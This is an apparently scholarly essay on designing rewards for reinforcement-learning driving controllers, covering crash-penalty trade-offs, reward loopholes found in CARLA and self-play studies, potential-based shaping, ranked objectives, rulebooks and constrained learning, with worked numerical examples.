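In the original CARLA results, the controller crashed into a car or a fixed object about once every 0.24 km in its training town and weather. At that rate, driving earns more than staying parked only if the crash penalty is below about 240. Once the car manages 10 km between crashes, the limit rises to 10,000. A designer who wanted to end at the drunk teenager's level would have to raise the penalty more than 8,000-fold as the car improved, and learning algorithms have trouble with very large numbers. Knox and colleagues left it to future work to demonstrate that a car can learn from a reward that passes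 the checks.

Designers have good reason to check whether a reward favours staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier controller whose reward penalised collisions and leaving the road but did not reward progress. If other traffic brakes for a stationary car, the best behaviour under such a reward is never to move. That controller drove anyway, partly because it also learned to imitate human drivers, and partly because its simulator replayed recorded traffic, which would run into a car that stood still.

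*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 rewards in CARLA, including one that only penalises collisions. Cars trained on that reward with two different algorithms averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h and covered 5 and 15 metres per episode. Another reward, LORD, penalises undesired states without encouraging good ones, and cars trained on it averaged 0.17 km/h. With a variant called LORD-Speed, the average was 18.9 km/h.

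A car may stand still because it learned poorly, even if its reward does not favour standing still. One reward in the same comparison gives credit for progress and overtaking, yet its cars averaged only 1.25 km/h. Wasif and colleagues used the same network and training settings for all the rewards, and these may not have suited that one. Comparing returns on paper shows that the collision-only reward does favour standing still, because no drive can earn more than the 0 that a parked car gets. Under the reward that includes progress, a completed trip should earn more than standing still, so poor learning is the likelier explanation.

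Judging safety by a single number can also be misleading. The cars with the lowest average speed at impact in the comparison, 0.003 km/h, look the safest because they hardly moved. They averaged 0.20 km/h and never reached a destination.

At the other extreme, a lenient reward can still produce a careful driver. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a reward modelled on Gigaflow, an earlier driving system. It gives 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints along the route and subtracts up to 2.4 for a collision at 50 km/h. Ignoring some very small terms, a completed trip scores 2, a crash halfway scores −1.4 and a parked car scores 0. The reward passes the comparison of crash and parked car, but a driver needs only seven completed trips for every ten such crashes to match the score of a parked car.

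Gigaflow nevertheless drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, according to the figure Sisask and colleagues quote. A skilled driver can usually avoid a crash without giving up much progress, so even a small crash penalty gives it enough reason to. The indifference point therefore can't predict how often a trained car will crash. It shows how much risk the reward makes worth taking when the only alternative is to stay put. Cars on real roads will sometimes face that choice, for example in thick fog.

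### Comparing returns to confirm a loophole

Checking a reward on paper only covers the drives that someone thinks of. Training reveals others, such as driving in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. Such behaviour is usually called "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", but Knox and colleagues dislike these names because they imply that the agent is at fault for doing exactly what it is rewarded for.

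When a trained car does something strange, the designer can take the recorded drive, edit it just enough to remove the strange behaviour, and calculate the return of both versions. If the original drive has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. If the edited drive has the higher return, the reward ranks these two drives correctly and the fault is probably in the training.

Jaeger and colleagues noticed suspicious behavior when they retrained Roach. After about 2 million steps, the car stopped at traffic lights and stayed there when they turned green. The reward function rewards the car for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. A car waiting at a red light therefore receives the full speed reward at every step with no risk of a collision. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green for a short time, so a car that sits through the green soon receives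 the full speed reward again.

A rough calculation shows when waiting at a green light gives more reward than driving on. Suppose the light stays green for 5 seconds and then red for 30, and the speed term gives up to 1 per step of a tenth of a second. A car that waits gets nothing for the 50 green steps and then 1 per step for the 300 red ones. At Roach's discount factor of 0.99, its discounted total is 57.5. If the car drives on for the same 35 seconds, its discounted total is about 97 times its average reward per step. Waiting is therefore better only for a car that averages less than about 0.59 per step, which may well be true of a beginner that weaves and crashes but not of a good driver.

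This fits what happened later in training. In many of the runs, the car no longer waited at green lights, but it seems to have kept a trace of the habit. In one example, a fully trained car approached a green light at 4 m/s, slowed to 3 m/s near the light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it was trying to catch the next red light, but it may also have slowed down because junctions are dangerous. Comparing the return from this approach with the return from a steady 4 m/s, over many junctions, would help to tell the two explanations apart. Jaeger and colleagues later replaced the reward with a simpler one.

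The Roach reward has another flaw, which comes from its route planner. The planner picks a lane for every stretch of road and changes lanes at fixed places, and the episode ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. The car therefore can't pick its lane to suit the traffic. If another vehicle occupies the new lane where the car is due to change, the car has to stop and wait, possibly in the middle of a highway. In practice it often failed to stop and hit the other vehicle. Here the corrected drive, in which the car stays in its lane until there is a gap, earns less because the episode ends early.

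The racing-game controller is the one loophole that Knox and colleagues found in the published driving papers. Its designers tried several rewards, including

$$r = v\,(\cos\alpha - d)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed along the road, $\alpha$ is the angle between the car and the road, and $d$ is the distance from the middle of the road. A racing driver cuts corners to take them faster. Under this formula, a car that points straight ahead but has an offset of $d = 0.2$ loses a fifth of its reward, so it must go 25% faster just to break even. Jaritz and colleagues noticed that their cars did not take the best line because they always tried to stay in the centre of the track. They also tested a version that ignores the offset until the car reaches the edge of the road.

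Despite that loophole, the cars raced tolerably well, and a designer who only watched them might have blamed the algorithm for the lost time. Most of the eight papers with hints that Knox and colleagues examined closely report other measures of the trained cars' performance but not the return, so a reader can't tell whether a car that crashes a lot failed to maximise its reward or maximised a flawed one.

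### Red lights and stop signs in self-play

Sisask and colleagues went through their cars' mistakes one by one. They want to run a learned driving policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, and trained it by self-play, in which the same policy controls many vehicles at once. The simulator placed 32 vehicles at a time in a small area of a detailed map of the city. Training took 8 to 10 days on one Nvidia data-centre chip.

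Of their two models, the one that was better at avoiding collisions hit other vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA about as rarely as Gigaflow did. But it broke so many traffic rules that its driving score on the simulator's older leaderboard routes was 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93. They watched recordings of 110 red-light violations to find out why.

About 16% of the violations came from a loophole. The training simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across only the lane that leads into the junction, and penalises a car for touching the line while it is red. Some cars swerved into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through the junction without a penalty.

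The reward penalized this detour only lightly. At the highest setting, driving over a red line subtracts 1, while facing the wrong way subtracts at most 0.025 per step. If the simulator measures the car's angle against the oncoming lane, a one-second detour subtracts 0.25, which is a quarter of the penalty for crossing the line and no more than the reward for one waypoint. Whether the detour also earns more than waiting depends on how long the light would have stayed red.

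The other 84% are counted the same way in CARLA's statistics but have a different cause. In these cases the car crossed the stop line before the light turned red, so it had not broken the rule it was trained on. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light changes, and Sisask and colleagues suspect that this mismatch between the two rules explains these cases. A designer who saw only the total might have raised the red-light penalty, but this would have changed little, since the training reward gives no penalty in either case. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, which would at least stop the car from using the oncoming lane to avoid the penalty.

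Gigaflow committed hardly any red-light violations, although Sisask and colleagues believe that it had much the same reward and the same model of traffic lights. If they are right, one controller exploited a loophole that another did not. Good behavior by one trained car is therefore weak evidence that its reward has no loopholes, and a team that reuses the reward has to check for them again.

Stop signs were a missing outcome, and a deliberate one. The map of Tartu doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. Give-way signs are much more common there, so the team treated every line as a give-way line and set no penalty for crossing it. In CARLA, where stop signs count, they examined 117 violations:

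- In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction or none that the car needed to deal with.
- In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

The cars had learned to avoid collisions at junctions, which the reward encourages, but had not learned the right-of-way rule. To test this directly, the team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a give-way line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the team hid the lines from the cars and repeated the test, the outcome changed in only one encounter, so the cars were apparently ignoring the lines.

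Similarly, the cars treated pedestrians inconsistently because no term in the reward covers giving way to them. When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crossing, the cars stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking, the cars stopped in 14%, passed behind the person in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. Passing behind a pedestrian would count against a driver in a driving test, but under this reward it is as good as stopping and saves time.

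Sisask and colleagues want to add a reward for giving way, but they have not found a general method for calculating whether a car has done so at a line. Someone who checks a reward for missing outcomes can notice that giving way is absent and still not have a formula for it.

### Testing the weights and the ranking

A designer can also check whether a weight is large enough to matter without training a new policy for every value. During training, the Tartu simulator gives each car its own random weights for most of the reward terms and includes them in the car's observation. A single policy learns to drive recklessly when the collision weight is low and carefully when it is high, so the team can compare how it drives under different weights.

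Cars with a very low weight left the road more often, but raising the weight above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, brought no further improvement. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although they appear in only about 19% of all possible pairs. If one car in a pair had a low weight, the other car's weight hardly mattered, presumably because a careful driver can't always avoid a reckless one.

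A designer who saw the first of these results would know not to spend time raising the off-road weight further. But the method covers only the range of weights used in training, and the results may differ for a policy trained on one fixed set of weights. It also takes more training, because the network has to learn many ways of driving instead of one.

The comparison between a crash and a parked car can be extended to more drives. Muslimani and colleagues' score, which measures how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking of episodes, would suit this test. With three drives, people would rank the completed trip first, the parked car second and the crash last. The CARLA reward ranks the crash above the parked car, so it gets two of the three pairs right and one wrong, for a score of 0.33 out of a possible 1.

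However, the score drops by the same amount whether a reward misorders two slightly different lane changes or prefers the crash to the parked car. With 12 drives there are 66 pairs, so a reward that makes only the second mistake still scores 0.97. A designer who relies on the score should therefore also read through the pairs that came out wrong. Knox and colleagues make a related point about their own comparison, which shows that a flaw exists but doesn't measure how serious it is. They suggest looking at how strongly people prefer one drive to the other.

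## Can the learner be given hints without changing the goal?

Designers add hints to a driving reward because an untrained car almost never reaches its destination. If a route has ten junctions and a car steering at random gets through each one a third of the time, it will complete the route about once in 59,000 attempts. A small reward for staying in the lane gives the learner feedback within the first seconds.

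Knox and colleagues found such shaping rewards in 13 of the 19 driving publications they reviewed, and arguably in two more. Designers rewarded cars for steering straight at all times, for keeping away from other vehicles and for overtaking them. Eight of the papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping rewards. None of the eight separated these from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

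Separating objectives from hints matters because it can be worthwhile to give up some of one objective for another, but giving up any of an objective to satisfy a hint is a loss. Knox and colleagues give the example of a fuel term, which can conflict with safety when a car has to accelerate out of another's way. If both terms have the right weights, the penalty for a crash is far larger than the penalty for using fuel, so the car accelerates. If a hint rewards staying in the middle of the lane, a car that takes more risk to stay there gives up safety for something nobody wanted in itself. The designer may not notice this loss, because the same hint can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the car can reach.

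### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm describe the classic failure in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a distant goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the bicycle learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

If the bicycle gains reward for approaching the goal and loses none for moving away, it can earn more by riding in circles than by riding straight to the goal. Suppose it earns 1 for each metre it moves closer, and the goal is 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000. Riding in a circle 20 metres across takes it 20 metres closer and then 20 metres further away, so each lap earns 20. Without discounting, the circling bicycle has earned more than 1,000 by the end of its 51st lap.

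### Hints that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising that state is. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the learner receives the true reward plus the hint

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

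where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Adding up the discounted hints over three steps gives

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

Over any number of steps, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever a drive ends, the hints add up to $-\Phi_0$, which depends only on where the drive started. Every drive from that start gets the same addition, so the policy with the highest return before the hints still has the highest return with them.

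Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

For example, a car starts 30 metres from its destination and moves 10 metres per step, with a discount factor of 0.9. The potential is minus the remaining distance, so it rises from −30 at the start to 0 on arrival. The first step forward earns a hint of 0.9 × (−20) − (−30) = 12. The table compares the potential-based hints with two simpler rewards. The ordinary progress term adds 1 for each metre closer to the destination and subtracts 1 for each metre further away. The speed bonus adds 1 for each metre driven in any direction.

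| Drive | Potential-based hints, step by step | Their discounted total | Progress term | Speed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the destination | 12, 11, 10 | 30 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| One step forward, one back, then to the destination | 12, −7, 12, 11, 10 | 30 | 23.0 | 41.0 |
| Forward and back forever | 12, −7, 12, −7, … | 30 | 5.3 | 100 |
| Never moves | 3, 3, 3, … | 30 | 0 | 0 |

A car gets the largest speed bonus by never arriving, so a designer who used this bonus would need an arrival bonus of more than 90 to make driving directly to the destination better than going back and forth forever.

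The ordinary progress term is not neutral either, because it doesn't multiply the new potential by the discount factor. It ranks the direct drive first and the parked car last, which suits a term meant to define the goal, as in *CaRL*. Potential-based hints give the car no reason to arrive, so the true reward must provide one. If a designer replaced the progress term with these hints and forgot to reward arrival, parking would score as well as driving.

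For the same reason, anything that matters in itself needs an ordinary penalty. The sidewalk term in the original CARLA reward is close to potential-based, because it cancels the penalty when the car leaves the sidewalk. That would be harmless in a hint, but it makes the term far too weak as a traffic rule.

Lane position is a better candidate. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* uses a simulated humanoid robot to compare a direct reward, which gives the current value of $\Phi$ at every step, with the potential-based form, which rewards improvement in $\Phi$. A direct reward for lane position can keep rewarding a car indefinitely for being parked in the middle of the lane. If the potential is minus the distance from the lane centre, the parked car gets no reward, and a car that moves over for a pedestrian loses reward on the way out and recovers it on the way back.

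Potential-based hints don't correct a bad goal. The CARLA reward scores a drive that crashes halfway higher than staying parked, and the hints add the same amount to both scores, so the difference doesn't change.

### Crashes and time limits

The hints cancel only if the potential is zero at every final state, including a crash. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ. If a designer overlooks it and uses the distance covered as the potential, the hints can favour crashing over staying still. In the example above, a car that crashes after two steps keeps a discounted 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 from the hints, while a car that stays at the start gets 0.

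Setting the potential to zero at a crash restores the ranking, but it can make crashing look like the better move early in training. If the potential is minus the remaining distance, a car 20 metres from its destination receives a hint of 11 for driving on and 0 − (−20) = 20 for crashing. Crashing gains nothing over the whole drive, because the hints total 30 either way, but a learner at the start of training has not yet found out what follows each step.

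Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured this effect in a grid world. An agent trained with PPO has to cross a 9 × 9 grid to the opposite corner, passing through the only gap in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent sees only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares. They compared potentials based on straight-line distance and on the shortest safe path. They also tried a one-sided bonus that, like the bicycle's, adds reward for getting closer but doesn't subtract it for moving away. Each row of the table covers ten training runs.

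| Hints | View | Early training episodes that ended in lava | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 × 7 | 22.5% | 76% |
| Straight-line potential | 7 × 7 | 53.3% | 61% |
| Shortest-path potential | 7 × 7 | 28.9% | 93% |
| One-sided bonus | 7 × 7 | 7.7% | 0% |
| None | 5 × 5 | 18.7% | 71% |
| Straight-line potential | 5 × 5 | 58.2% | 71% |
| Shortest-path potential | 5 × 5 | 43.0% | 89% |

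Early deaths rose with both potentials and more than doubled with the straight-line one. They do little harm in a simulator, but they would matter for a car that continued to learn on a real road, because a guarantee about the best policy does not prevent crashes while the car learns.

When a time limit stops an episode, the right choice of final potential depends on the algorithm. The potential should be zero if the algorithm treats the cut-off as the end of the drive, but should keep its ordinary value if the algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Müller and Kudenko set it to zero, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary value. A mistake matters more in short episodes because discounting shrinks the leftover potential less. After the 324 steps that Khabibullaev and Dandekar allow, 4% of it would remain, compared with 37% after the 100 steps allowed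 in the junction task by Isele and colleagues.

### Choosing a potential

The guarantee holds for any potential, even a poor one, but how much the hints help depends heavily on which potential the designer chooses. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee also holds for a potential that changes during training, so the designer can improve the potential along the way.

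Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value of each state as the potential, meaning the highest expected return that any policy can get from there. Every best action then earns zero on average and every other action earns less, so the learner only has to compare immediate rewards. But *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that calculating these values requires the solution that training is supposed to find. It uses the learner's current estimates instead. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that this helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

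In the lava world, the shortest-path potential helped and the straight-line one did not. Without hints, the agents soon learned to avoid the lava, and most of their later failures came from not finding the gap. The shortest path leads through the gap, while the straight line can lead into the lava. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no hints was borderline with the wide view and clear with the narrow one, by the statistical test Khabibullaev and Dandekar had chosen beforehand.

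For a car, the remaining distance along the route works like the shortest path as long as the road is clear. If a van blocks the lane, the potential still rises as the car approaches it. A better potential would account for traffic, which is possible in a simulator because this information is needed only to calculate the reward, not to drive the car. But the designer would then have to rate how promising every traffic situation is, which means solving much of the driving problem already.

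### The best policy and the one the car learns

A real training run stops well short of the best policy, and the theorem does not cover the policy it ends with. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested an easier grid, with a wall in place of the lava. With the narrow view, all ten runs without hints learned the task, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did, and their agents went in loops until time ran out.

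One possible cause of the failures was the small hint that an agent gets for standing still, like the 3 per step that the parked car gets in the example. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out had an undiscounted total of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for one that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then shifted the potential so that standing still brought a small penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, so this hint cannot be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

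Müller and Kudenko found that good hints can also fail when the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is are too high or too low. They gave an agent on a 25 × 25 grid the ideal potential, which is the optimal value of each state, and varied only those estimates. With initial estimates of 0, the agent learned quickly. With estimates of 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. If they start too low, the agent repeats the first action it tries because that action turns out better than estimated.

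For algorithms that keep a table of values, shaping with a fixed potential has exactly the same effect as adding the potential to the initial value estimates. Potential-based shaping is therefore one way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge into the initial estimates rather than the reward. A neural network has no table to fill in, so shaping is more useful there and its effect is harder to predict.

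*RECREG* (2026), a study of safety constraints in reinforcement learning, also reports mixed results from a grid world. An automatically generated potential made one algorithm settle on a worse policy. With another algorithm, the agent ended up acting cautiously and earning no reward.

### Hints in recent driving research

Grid worlds are very different from traffic, and driving research offers little evidence of its own. Knox notes in his lecture that none of the eight papers examined closely used a recognised safe method of shaping. Recent work still tends to add hints directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes shaping as effective in practice, but warns that combining lane-keeping hints with safety terms can make a car follow slow traffic indefinitely.

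Zhang and colleagues, whose motorway car learns from a rule-based demonstrator, tested a constant bonus of 2 for every demonstrated action. Ideal driving earns about 0.97 per step under their ordinary reward, so a demonstrated action that earns nothing else still receives about twice as much as ideal driving. They cite earlier research in which such a bonus helped learners surpass imperfect demonstrations. However, the bonus does not cancel over a drive, and it favours the demonstrator's choices even where the demonstrator is wrong. Delavari and colleagues also warn that when demonstrations and rewards are mixed in this way, the same manoeuvre can earn a high reward when the demonstrator performs it and a low one when the car tries it. This can inflate the estimated value of the demonstrated actions and destabilise learning.

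### Raising the collision penalty gradually

A hint can also be temporary. For the collision penalty, Knox and colleagues suggest annealing, which means fixing the true value first, starting training with a much smaller one and raising it as the car improves. The difference between the two values is a shaping reward. If the true penalty is 2 million and training starts with 200, each early crash in effect comes with a hint of +1,999,800. This hint is not potential-based, and while it lasts, the best policy may be reckless. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the hint is gone and the best policy is the one the true reward defines. Knox and colleagues therefore list annealing among the safe methods.

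The penalty has to rise in step with the car's ability. Raising it from about 240, the limit for the original CARLA controller, to 2 million, the limit for a drunk teenager, takes 13 doublings, and the car has to halve its crash rate before each one. The car parks and stops gaining experience if the designer raises the penalty too early, and it practises risks that it will later have to unlearn if the designer waits too long.

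The last stages would be the slowest. At 30 km/h and ten steps a second, a car that drives 2,000 km between crashes goes 2.4 million steps without one. Over 300 million steps, the length of the main training run for *CaRL*, it would crash about 125 times, and those crashes would be its only direct experience of the full penalty.

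## Can priorities or limits replace the weights?

Under a weighted sum, enough progress or comfort can make up for a collision. If a designer added a smoothness bonus of 0.01 per step to the 2026 MetaDrive reward, under seven minutes of smooth driving would offset the collision penalty of 40.

Researchers who want to rule out such trades keep the objectives separate. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the learner receives a list of rewards, one per objective, and estimates a separate return for each. The designer still has to decide what the car does when the objectives conflict. Many methods still combine the estimates in a weighted sum. The alternatives are to rank the objectives or set limits on some of them.

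### Safety first, then everything else

The strictest ranking is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order. The car compares two actions on safety and considers the next objective only if they tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a theoretical paper on such rankings, points out that even the smallest gain in the top objective therefore outweighs any gain in the one below.

Learned estimates almost never tie, so the lower-priority objectives rarely affect the choice. If a network estimates the safety return at −0.0312 for braking and −0.0313 for driving on, the car brakes, although the difference is probably noise.

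Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treated near-ties as ties. Their car drives through a junction of a major and a minor road in SUMO, a traffic simulator, and chooses among nine actions. It has four objectives, in this order:

1. Valid lane changes: a hand-written rule blocks moves into lanes that don't exist and lane changes inside the junction.
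2. Safety: −1 for a collision, or for a time to collision that is below 3 seconds and still falling.
3. Traffic rules: −1 for failing to give way, −0.02 for failing to go when the car has right of way, and up to −1 for being in the wrong lane for a turn.
4. Speed and comfort: a hand-written rule prefers to accelerate up to the speed limit and avoids harsh actions.

Each objective works as a filter. It passes on only the actions

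$$A_i = \{a \in A_{i-1} : Q_i(a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_i(a') + \tau_i\}$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the estimated return for objective $i$ after action $a$, and $\tau_i$ is a tolerance, set to −0.2 in training. Suppose the safety estimates are −0.05 for braking, −0.10 for holding speed and −0.60 for accelerating. The cut-off is −0.25, so accelerating drops out. If the car has to give way, the traffic-rule estimates might be −0.1 for braking and −0.8 for holding speed. Only braking is then left, whatever the speed rule prefers.

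Li and Czarnecki trained three controllers for up to 30 hours and tested each in 1,000 random episodes.

| Controller | Collisions | Failures to give way | Wrong lane for a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, with a separate safety estimate for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The improvement in the bottom row comes from a better way of estimating danger, so the ranking explains at most the fall from 32.9% to 10.9%. It may explain only part of that fall, because the ranked controllers also had two hand-written rules. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights for the sum and found none that did significantly better. They concede that a good set might exist, but they would have had to retrain the controller to test each one.

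Few people would put comfort above collisions, so the order is easy to defend, but the tolerance is harder to defend because −0.2 means nothing to a passenger. Li and Czarnecki tuned the safety tolerance by hand after training. This is still trial and error, but it takes much less computation than tuning a weight because the car doesn't have to learn again. The tolerance also applies afresh at every step, so they guarantee only that the safety return stays within $0.2/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible. At a discount factor of 0.99, that is 20, the penalty for 20 collisions.

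*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar filter with two networks, one for safety and one for speed, but sets the cut-off as a share of the best safety value. This cut-off works only when the values are positive. If the best value is −0.1 and the share is 0.9, the cut-off is −0.09, which no action reaches.

Weights also survive inside an objective. Among the traffic rules, one failure to give way counts as much as 50 steps of needless waiting.

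### Rulebooks

A designer may not want to rank every pair of objectives. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method that lets the designer leave some pairs unranked. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, and used the method in conventional planning software, which compares possible paths and picks the best.

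A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order. Each rule measures how badly a drive breaks some requirement, such as by the time spent above the speed limit or the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that can't avoid breaking a rule should therefore still break it as little as possible. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less severely.

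Suppose a stopped car blocks the lane, and the planner has four paths to choose from.

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind the car | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| C: cross the line | no | yes | no | third shortest |
| D: cross the line by a wider margin | no | yes | no | longest |

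In this rulebook, not being blocked ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane-keeping and clearance are in between, with no order between them. Path A ranks below all the others, and C ranks above D because C is shorter. The rulebook does not rank B against C, so the developer has to add a priority. The car squeezes past if lane-keeping comes first and crosses the line if clearance does. Censi and colleagues tested both orders with the planner for their research car, a Renault Zoe, and the planned path changed accordingly. In another of their examples, an obstacle is too close for the car to stop. The car crosses a double solid line because the rule against collisions outranks the rule about the line.

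Other priorities are more controversial. In one test, the planner received false information that two vehicles were moving slowly towards the car from 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. At 9.5 m/s and with braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed 12.9 metres to stop, so it couldn't avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more gently. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. A strict order makes the car choose a collision that isn't its fault over one that is, however much harder the impact.

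The designer chooses the order of the rules and the measure for each one. An order is easier to justify in public than a weight, because anyone can understand and dispute "clearance before lane-keeping". Censi and colleagues want national regulations to settle the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate. They consider every priority open to discussion except putting human safety first. Their own cars used about 15 rules, and they estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen ranked groups.

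One priority order may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above the rules of the road and drive against traffic. Rulebooks also don't remove weights entirely, since developers may merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In one of Censi and colleagues' tests, the weight on turning changed the path the car took to change lanes near a junction. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats the ordinary weighted sum as the special case in which all rules have equal rank.

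### Ranked objectives inside the learner

*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) based a learning car's reward on a rulebook, but the learner still received a single number. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) built the ranking into the learner itself, in a driving paper also called *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They ranked safety (no collisions and no leaving the road) first, followed by risk, lane-keeping, progress and comfort.

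For each action and objective, the network estimates quantiles of the return. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below one time in ten. The method puts these estimates on a common scale and builds an ideal from the best value across all actions at each quantile. It then calculates how far each action falls short of the ideal on average. One action beats another if its shortfall is smaller by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. Otherwise the two tie, and the method compares them on the next objective.

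Suppose a car is waiting at a junction, and three quantiles of the rescaled safety return are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for waiting and −1.6, 0.4 and 0.7 for pulling out. The ideal is −0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Waiting falls short of it by 0.10 on average and pulling out by 0.47, a difference of 0.37. With a tolerance of 0.2, the car waits, but with a tolerance of 0.4 the actions tie, and the car may pull out to serve a lower-priority objective.

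The printed formula is equivalent to comparing averages, although Abouelazm and colleagues present it as comparing whole distributions. The ideal is never below either action, so the difference in shortfall always equals the difference in average return. In the example, the averages are 0.20 and −0.17, which again differ by 0.37. An action with a small chance of a terrible outcome therefore ties with one that is slightly bad every time if their averages match.

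They tested the method in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. The car sensed its surroundings with a camera and lidar (a laser scanner), and chose a target speed and a position in the lane. They trained each version three times and tested it at three junctions not used in training. The baseline was the same type of network trained on a weighted sum of the same terms.

| Traffic density | Success, weighted sum | Success, ranked | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ranked |
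|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7% | 81.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 67.9% | 47.2% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.4% | 63.7% | 53.8% | 35.3% |

The ranked controller did better at every density, and its results varied much less between runs. Separate estimates alone don't explain the gain, because a version that estimated each objective separately and then averaged the estimates did worse than the weighted sum at every density.

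However, much of the advantage depends on the tolerance. The ranked results in the table are for a tolerance of 0.2. At 0.4, success in the densest traffic was 45.5%, only two points higher than with the weighted sum. Abouelazm and colleagues compared the tolerances at the same junctions used for the final results, but set the baseline's weights by a scheme from their earlier work. The comparison therefore probably overstates the ranking's advantage somewhat.

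The tolerance is also no easier to justify than a weight. People can judge whether a collision penalty should equal 40 metres of progress, but a tolerance of 0.2 on a rescaled return doesn't correspond to any particular number of crashes. Even with collisions ranked first, the car crashed in more than a third of the runs in dense traffic. The ranking is applied to the network's estimates, so it doesn't help when those estimates are wrong.

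### Capping collisions

With a limit, the designer picks one objective to maximise and caps the others:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return from progress under policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is the expected cost, such as the number of collisions per drive, and $d$ is the cap. This is constrained reinforcement learning. The usual way to solve it is to subtract the cost with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier:

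$$L = J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d)$$

The policy learns to maximise $L$. Meanwhile, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the car exceeds the cap and lowers it when the car stays below:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the cap is 0.02 collisions per drive, the multiplier is 5 and $\eta$ is 10. If the latest batch of drives averages 0.17 collisions, the new multiplier is

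$$5 + 10 \times (0.17 - 0.02) = 6.5$$

and each collision now subtracts 6.5 instead of 5. If the next batch has no collisions at all, the multiplier falls only to 6.3, because the collision rate can't go below zero. Undoing one bad batch takes eight perfect ones.

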